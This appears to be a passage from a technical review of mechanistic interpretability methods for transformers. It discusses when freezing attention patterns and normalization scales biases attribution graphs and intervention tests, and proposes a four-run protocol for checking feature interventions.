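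The researchers varied these weights for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of factual prompts. Scores for input tokens were most accurate when 50% to 70% of the credit went to the content paths. Scores for heads and neurons were most accurate when about 20% went to the content paths and the rest to queries, keys and gates.

This is evidence that freezing attention does more harm when we're looking for important internal components than when we're looking for important words. A plausible reason is that an important word usually also supplies content, while many heads and neurons matter mainly because they affect which information later layers use. The test changed attention and gates together, so the 80% isn't an estimate for attention patterns alone.

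With the default weights, the method ranked components on the factual prompts better than attribution patching, scoring 123.5 against 81.4. The score reflects how much of the answer's probability remains when only the top-ranked components are active. It can exceed 100 because the inactive components can include ones that oppose the answer. On indirect object identification, the two methods were nearly equal, at 86.9 and 84.4, and a crude ranking of heads by activation size beat both with 92.9.

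The researchers also compared their scores for all 1,024 heads with exact activation patching on the second task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. They always agreed on the sign for heads with a real effect. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

### Matching the treatment to the component

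Whether to freeze the normalization scale depends on how the contributions will be used. If they have to add up to the logit, the scale must be frozen, because multiplying the final residual stream by its gradient gives contributions that add up to almost zero. For predicting the effect of replacing a whole residual stream, freezing is also more accurate in the toy analysis, but Baroni and colleagues' test suggests that the gain may be small in practice. For a single head or neuron, the derivative usually gives a better estimate. Neither approximation is necessary at the final normalization, because recomputing the scale there takes little computation.

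For MLP activation functions, the RelP results favour the ratio over the slope. The improvement was large in most of the models, though we can't fully separate it from the effect of the frozen scale.

The evidence on freezing attention patterns is mixed when the aim is to rank the words of a prompt. Freezing did better in BERT on short texts, while AttnLRP did better in larger models, partly for reasons that may be unrelated to attention. Freezing is the wrong choice when the aim is to find heads or features that act through queries and keys, because it sets the attribution for those effects to zero by construction. A plain gradient is a poor substitute if the head is saturated. Recomputing the softmax, as AtP\* does, takes little enough compute to be the default. QK attribution can then show which features produced the attention score.

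Some causes can be found only by rerunning the model with several changes at once. Suppose two features each add 8 to token A's score, for a total of 16. Removing only one leaves the score at 8 and the attention weight on A at 0.9997, so even AtP\* assigns each feature almost no effect, although removing both lowers the head's output by 2.0. Large changes can also require a rerun, and Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary activation patching for whole layers.

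Model size is a further reason for caution. On Qwen2-7B, RelP's correlations with activation patching were only 0.55 to 0.62, much lower than on the smaller models. Before relying on a gradient-based ranking in a model of that size or larger, we would patch the top-ranked components and a random sample of lower-ranked ones.

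## Testing an attribution by intervention

Researchers also check an attribution graph by rerunning the model. The graph describes the local replacement model, so its edges are only hypotheses about the original model, and Lindsey and colleagues recommend validating them with interventions. A researcher changes a feature, reruns the original model, and compares the result with the graph's prediction. But if the rerun freezes the same attention patterns as the graph, the comparison can't reveal errors caused by freezing them.

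### Changing a feature that the model doesn't contain

The original model contains MLPs and no transcoder features, so researchers have to change a feature indirectly, through the MLP outputs that it helps to reconstruct. To multiply the activation $a_s$ of feature $s$ by a factor $M$, they change the MLP output $y^\ell$ of layer $\ell$ to

$$y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,d_s^{\,\ell}$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the feature writes to that layer. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and a factor of −1 reverses it. The rest of the MLP output stays in place, including the part that the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

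Intervening on a feature is simple if it writes to one layer. The features of a cross-layer transcoder write to many, and changing each of these layers during an ordinary forward pass can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature accounts for 1.0 of what MLP 2 writes in some direction and 1.0 of what MLP 3 writes, and MLP 3 writes its share only because it reads MLP 2's. If we subtract 1.0 from MLP 2's output, MLP 3's share disappears too. If we then also subtract 1.0 from MLP 3's output, the two layers are left with a total of −1.0, although removing the feature should leave zero.

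Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with **constrained patching**:

1. Choose a range of layers in which to change the feature's output.
2. Compute the changed MLP outputs for these layers from the activations of the original run.
3. Clamp the MLPs in the range to these outputs.
4. Let all the MLPs after the range respond as usual.

In the example, both shares become zero, as they should. But the MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change. If the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, the input to a feature in layer 3 changes, but the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 don't respond to any resulting changes. If the range covered the whole model, no MLP could respond, and the experiment would measure only direct effects.

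The last layer of the range therefore affects the result. In the acronym example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its features for "Analytics" act mostly through other features in layers 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extends further, because a longer range also clamps the layers they act through. For each group of features, they used the end layer that lowered the logit most, which makes the test easier to pass. Choosing the range beforehand on other prompts would be stricter.

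**Iterative patching** lets the features inside the range respond to the intervention. It recomputes every feature that reads from a changed layer, uses the new values to compute the next layer, and puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model at the end of the range. This captures more of the feature's effect, but only as the transcoder represents it, and errors accumulate because each layer encodes and decodes again. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it limits indirect effects.

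Neither procedure specifies what happens to attention. In their perturbation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns at their values from the unperturbed run, so the results exclude any effect of a perturbation on where heads attend.

### Why a frozen test confirms direct edges

Suppose the patched range ends at the layer where the target feature $t$ reads, and the attention patterns and normalization scales are frozen. The change in the target's pre-activation is then

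$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,A_{s\to t}$$

where $A_{s\to t}$ is the edge from the graph. With an edge of 1.5, removing the source lowers the pre-activation by 1.5, and reversing the source lowers it by 3.0. The experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge, so it can't fail unless the code has a bug. It would even succeed for a meaningless feature whose output the error vector cancels.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention patterns are frozen, and that confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention layer is also the layer of the target's encoder. An unfrozen normalization scale could still change the size of the effect. Their experiments instead test whether the graph correctly predicts knock-on effects.

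For example, a graph may show that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes some token. Suppose B falls below its threshold without A, as in the earlier example, and the edge from B to C is 1.2. If we remove A, B is guaranteed to switch off, and the graph predicts that C will then lose 1.2. For this to happen in the original model, an MLP that receives the altered input must reduce its contribution to C's input by the right amount. The MLP might respond much more weakly, so that C loses only 0.3. That result would count against the graph even though B switched off as predicted.

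The study of arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku includes tests of this kind. In the graph for "36+59=", one pathway computes the last digit of the sum and others compute its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum is 95" weakened several steps later. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98.

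This supports the separation into pathways. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact numbers. The answer 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, which would fit the model using the 9 twice, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for the 9 are reversed, and the model answered 91.

Freezing attention patterns during an intervention also makes it too easy to confirm that two groups of features are unconnected. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features greatly changed the prediction but had a comparatively small effect on the other group. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the two groups act in parallel. If one group influenced the other by changing where a head attends, neither the graph nor this experiment would have shown it.

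The same limitation applies to their suspicion that "National" in the acronym prompt acts mainly through attention patterns. Suppressing the "National" features with frozen patterns would probably change little whether or not they are right, so settling the question requires a run that recomputes the patterns.

### How well graphs predict perturbations

Besides testing individual mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict the effects of perturbations in general. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn with constrained patching and recorded how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence on the logits, summed over all paths in the graph, predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation.

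They then compared pairs of features. For each source feature, they patched three layers, starting with the one where its encoder reads, and measured the relative change in the activations of later features. The Spearman correlation between a source's influence on a target in the graph and the measured change averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. A Spearman correlation compares rank orders and equals 1 if they match exactly. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

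A correlation of 0.72 is fairly good evidence that influence scores identify the right pairs in a model with frozen attention. But both quantities are absolute values, so the test doesn't check whether a feature excites or inhibits its target. It also includes targets that read from a patched layer, where the direct part of the effect was nearly certain to agree. A correlation for distant pairs alone would reveal more about how accurate the graph is. And a source that acts only through attention patterns appears to have no effect in either measurement, so such pairs can raise the agreement.

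A third set of experiments tested the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model at one token position, and compared how activations changed in later layers. They perturbed random directions, the directions that encoders read, and upstream features, which they consider the most natural of the three.

One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If we normalize by the squared size of the true change, a model that predicted no change at all would have an error of 1. Let the true change have length 1 and the predicted change length $r$. The error is then

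$$1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta$$

With a cosine of 0.8, the smallest possible error is 0.36, at $r = 0.8$, so an error of 0.4 comes almost entirely from the wrong direction. This is approximate because both reported numbers are averages.

The discrepancies grew over further layers. The predicted direction of the change gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size could be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, and their errors started lower but accumulated slightly faster in the largest versions, so graphs built from them aren't clearly more reliable.

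Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes are wrong because the local replacement model doesn't recompute normalization scales. Suppose a residual stream of length 5 receives a perpendicular perturbation of length 12, which makes its total length 13. If the normalization scale equals the stream's length and stays frozen at 5, the next layer receives a perturbation of length $12/5 = 2.4$. The original model divides by 13, so its next layer receives one of length 0.92. The perturbation points the same way in both models but is 2.6 times as large in the frozen one, and this error carries into the next layer's response. The explanation is plausible, and rerunning the original model with frozen scales would test it directly.

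The researchers froze attention patterns in both models, so these measurements don't include errors caused by freezing them. They describe their predictions as reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers later. A claim about a long chain of features therefore needs a measurement at the end of the chain, even if each step looks right.

### Steering beyond natural values

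Removing a feature often changes the output too little to see, so Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values. When they added a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often set its activation well above its usual level.

Even when a feature plays the role the graph suggests, the experiment probably captures only part of its mechanism. Many features do similar jobs, so each may carry only a fraction of a signal. In the acronym study, the "say D_" group contained six features and the "say _A" group only one. Reversing "say _A" with a factor of −1 had little effect on the logit, but a factor of −5 had a clear effect. Constrained patching also misses whatever a feature writes after the patched range, and later layers may compensate for the loss.

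But intervening on a feature that matters little would produce much the same result, since a strong enough push can change the output through a minor influence. By the earlier formula, a factor of −5 changes a direct target's input by six times the edge weight. One way to distinguish the two cases is to vary the factor from 1 down to 0 and then below zero, and report the whole curve. Another is to push equally hard on unrelated features that are active at the same position. If those pushes change the answer as easily, the original result is weak evidence of the feature's role.

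Negative factors also create states that the transcoder can't produce, because JumpReLU never outputs a negative activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods often push representations outside the model's natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless, for example when later layers don't respond to the direction of the shift. A large factor therefore calls for more checks but doesn't by itself invalidate a result.

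### From Dallas to Sacramento

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues used their circuit-tracer library to test whether Gemma-2-2B finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by way of Texas. They took the Texas features from the graph for this prompt and the California features from the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland". On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. (This presumably means their value on the Oakland prompt, since ten times zero is still zero.)

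They constrained the intervention to layers 16 to 21, which is late enough for all the changed features to have an effect. These are the probabilities of some likely next tokens:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 0.303 |
| San | not in the top five | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |

The generic continuations "not" and "the" hardly changed, so the intervention seems to have replaced one state with another without broadly disrupting the model. This is good evidence that later layers use these features to choose a capital.

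The experiment is weaker evidence about how the model normally arrives at Austin. Lindsey and colleagues note that the graph also contains shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin. Reversing the Texas features at four times their normal strength might overwhelm a shortcut that would be enough to produce Austin if those features were merely absent. The experiment also changed two groups of features at once. Setting only the Texas features to zero would show whether the model needs them, and adding the California features at their normal strength would show whether they can compete with the shortcut.

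Papers can use the word "ablated" for features that were multiplied by a negative number, so it helps to check the steering factor. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues use it for the Texas features, which they multiplied by −4, and for a group of Spanish features in another experiment, which they set to −2 times the original value while the model generated text. The model then switched to English when continuing a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan.

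The library uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching and a mode that measures only direct effects. The paper gives the patched layers for the Dallas experiment but doesn't state whether the attention patterns could change in response. This setting determines what the result means, so anyone who repeats the experiment should check it in the installed version of the library and report it.

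### Four runs of the same intervention

To find out how much freezing changes a result, we suggest repeating the intervention with attention patterns and normalization scales each frozen or live:

1. Run the unmodified model and store the attention patterns and the normalization scales at every layer and position.
2. Choose the intervention, the patched layers and the output to measure. Removing a feature, or setting it to its value on a comparable prompt, is better here than a large negative factor.
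3. Run the intervention four times, once for each combination, and leave everything else the same. In particular, the MLPs after the patched range should respond in all four runs.
4. Subtract the original output from each result.

A useful check before step 3 is to run the model with the stored values inserted and no other change. The output must match the original exactly. If it doesn't, the code inserts a value in the wrong place. Some models also normalize the queries and keys inside each head, so researchers should report whether they froze these normalization scales.

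Suppose we remove a feature and measure these changes in a logit:

| | Scale frozen | Scale live |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern frozen | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Pattern live | −1.6 | −1.1 |

Recomputing the scale while the pattern stays frozen changes the effect from −1.0 to −0.7, a contribution of +0.3. This could happen because removing the feature shortens the residual stream, so normalization amplifies everything that remains. Recomputing the pattern while the scale stays frozen changes the effect from −1.0 to −1.6, a contribution of −0.6, presumably because some head attends less to useful content without the feature.

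If the two contributions were independent, the effect with both live would be $-1.0 + 0.3 - 0.6 = -1.3$. The measured effect is −1.1, so the interaction between pattern and scale accounts for the remaining +0.2:

$$-1.1 = -1.0 + 0.3 - 0.6 + 0.2$$

One reason the effects of attention patterns and normalization scales can interact is that the model normalizes the residual stream before computing queries and keys. A change in the scale therefore also changes the attention scores, but this can affect the output only if both the scales and the attention patterns are recomputed during the intervention rather than frozen.

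Because of the interaction, the pattern contributes −0.6 if the scale is frozen and −0.4 if it is live. We can report the interaction separately, as above, or divide it equally, which gives −0.5 for the pattern and +0.4 for the scale. Reporting it separately is clearer, because nothing in the data supports an equal split.

This example also shows why two runs aren't enough. The attention pattern contributes more than half as much as the frozen effect, but the scale and the interaction happen to offset most of that contribution, which they might not do on another prompt. Someone who compared only the fully frozen run (−1.0) with the fully live one (−1.1) would miss this and might conclude that freezing hardly mattered.

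Averaging over prompts can also hide an attention pattern's contribution. If the pattern contributes −0.6 on half the prompts and +0.6 on the others, its average contribution is zero. Calculating the contribution for each prompt and reporting the spread is therefore safer.

### What the outcomes support

We should first compare the fully frozen run with the graph's own prediction, which we get by making the same change in the local replacement model and letting its features respond. If the prediction is −1.0, as in the fully frozen run above, the transcoder describes the MLPs well enough for this claim. If it is −1.8, the gap of 0.8 comes from the transcoder and its frozen error vectors, because both models have the same attention patterns and scales. The other three runs then show the effect of freezing in the original model. Without separating these two sources of error, we could not tell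 which one made a graph fail a live test.

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| All four effects agree | The frozen number also predicts the effect of the change in the live model | The same claim on other prompts |
| −1.0 with both frozen, about 0 with both live | The feature contributed along the frozen paths | The output depended on the feature |
| About 0 with both frozen, −1.0 with the pattern live | The feature acts through where heads attend | The graph's implied claim that the feature is irrelevant |
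| About 0 with both frozen, −1.0 with the scale live | The feature acts by changing the length of the residual stream | A claim that the feature promotes a particular token |
| −1.0 with both frozen, +0.5 with both live | The feature's copied content favours the token | A prediction that removing the feature would hurt the token |

The illustrative case, with effects of −1.0, −0.7, −1.6 and −1.1, falls between the rows. The sign is the same in all four runs, so we can say that the feature supports the token. It contributes about 1.0 with the pattern and scale held fixed, and removing it from the live model has an effect of −1.1. The graph's path isn't the whole mechanism, because a response of −0.6 runs through attention patterns that the graph doesn't explain.

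If the attention pattern matters, the next step is to find which heads respond and use QK attribution to explain their attention scores. If the normalization scale matters, we can unfreeze the scales one layer at a time. The final scale is the easiest to check. A large response there may affect all tokens' logits alike, which we can test by measuring a logit difference as well as the single logit.

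The fully live run measures the total effect only if every MLP can respond. Constrained patching over several layers clamps some MLPs, so its result lies between a direct and a total effect. This problem doesn't arise for a feature that writes to a single layer.

### Freezing some heads and not others

An intervention can freeze some attention patterns and let others change. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the other heads' patterns, probably because later heads could no longer compensate.

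Freezing the other heads during a test makes a small set of heads look more decisive than it is, because the frozen heads cannot compensate. The test shows that the set produces the behaviour when no other heads respond, which is different from showing that the behaviour depends on the set in the normal model. The two claims require different numbers of heads here, and reporting both numbers indicates how much backup the model has.

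Freezing a group of heads can also change the result when the group has nothing to do with the mechanism. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) includes a control for this. The study replaced one attention head's output with zeros and measured the loss in the model's accuracy, once with all later heads live and once with the outputs of four later heads frozen. It then calculated the share of the loss that freezing removed:

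$$M = 1 - \frac{\Delta R^2\ \text{(ablated, later heads frozen)}}{\Delta R^2\ \text{(ablated)}}$$

Here $M$ is the mediated fraction, unrelated to the steering factor, and $R^2$ measures how well the model's predictions fit. An $M$ of 1 would mean that the first head acts entirely through the four later heads, and an $M$ of 0 that it doesn't act through them at all.

Earlier tests that cut one connection at a time had identified the four heads as likely mediators. On the 20% of the data most affected by dust, freezing them together gave 0.030, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.064. Freezing four control heads from the same parts of the model gave −0.041, which means it slightly increased the loss. The suspected mediators therefore account for little of the first head's effect, and freezing unrelated heads can produce a difference about as large.

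The study froze complete head outputs, which include the copied content as well as the attention pattern, but the same control would improve the four-run protocol. If making the patterns of five suspected heads live changes an effect by 0.1, that change is hard to interpret until we know how much the effect changes when the patterns of five other heads from the same layers are made live instead.

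### Frozen and live tests in 2026 studies

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) sets features to zero or amplifies them while keeping attention patterns frozen to isolate the MLP pathway, then measures the change in the probability of the model's top prediction. Memory tasks often require a model to find the right item in earlier text, which may depend heavily on attention. The frozen tests can show that a feature matters once the attention heads have found the item, but not whether it helps them find it. The study also traces only prompts that the model answers correctly, so its circuits describe successful cases.

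*DifFRACT*, the study of image generators, freezes attention in its graphs but recomputes it in its tests. In a test, a transcoder computes the output of the MLP layer that contains the changed feature, and the rest of the model runs as usual, including many layers that the graphs don't cover. The researchers then judge the effect on the finished image. A graph can fail this test for more reasons than it could fail one with frozen attention, so success is stronger evidence that a feature has the suggested effect. It is weaker evidence for the particular path in the graph, because the change could have reached the image by a route that the graph omits.

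The researchers report that they built about 150 graphs and kept as cases the ones that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. If they had kept only the graphs whose interventions succeeded, the examples would reveal little about how often graphs are right.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines how models report the position in a text at which researchers injected a concept. The injection changes both where heads attend and what they copy. The study weights the change in copied content by the attention pattern from the injected run and subtracts the result from the output of 32 heads. The subtracted vectors are fixed, but everything after these heads responds to the subtraction.

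It also subtracts the five strongest components of the change and the remaining components in separate runs. The results support a causal role for the strongest components, though the size of the effect differs substantially between models. The study notes that the separate effects may not add up to the effect of removing the whole change, because later computation is nonlinear. For the same reason, in the four-run protocol, the result with both quantities live has to be measured rather than inferred from the other three runs.
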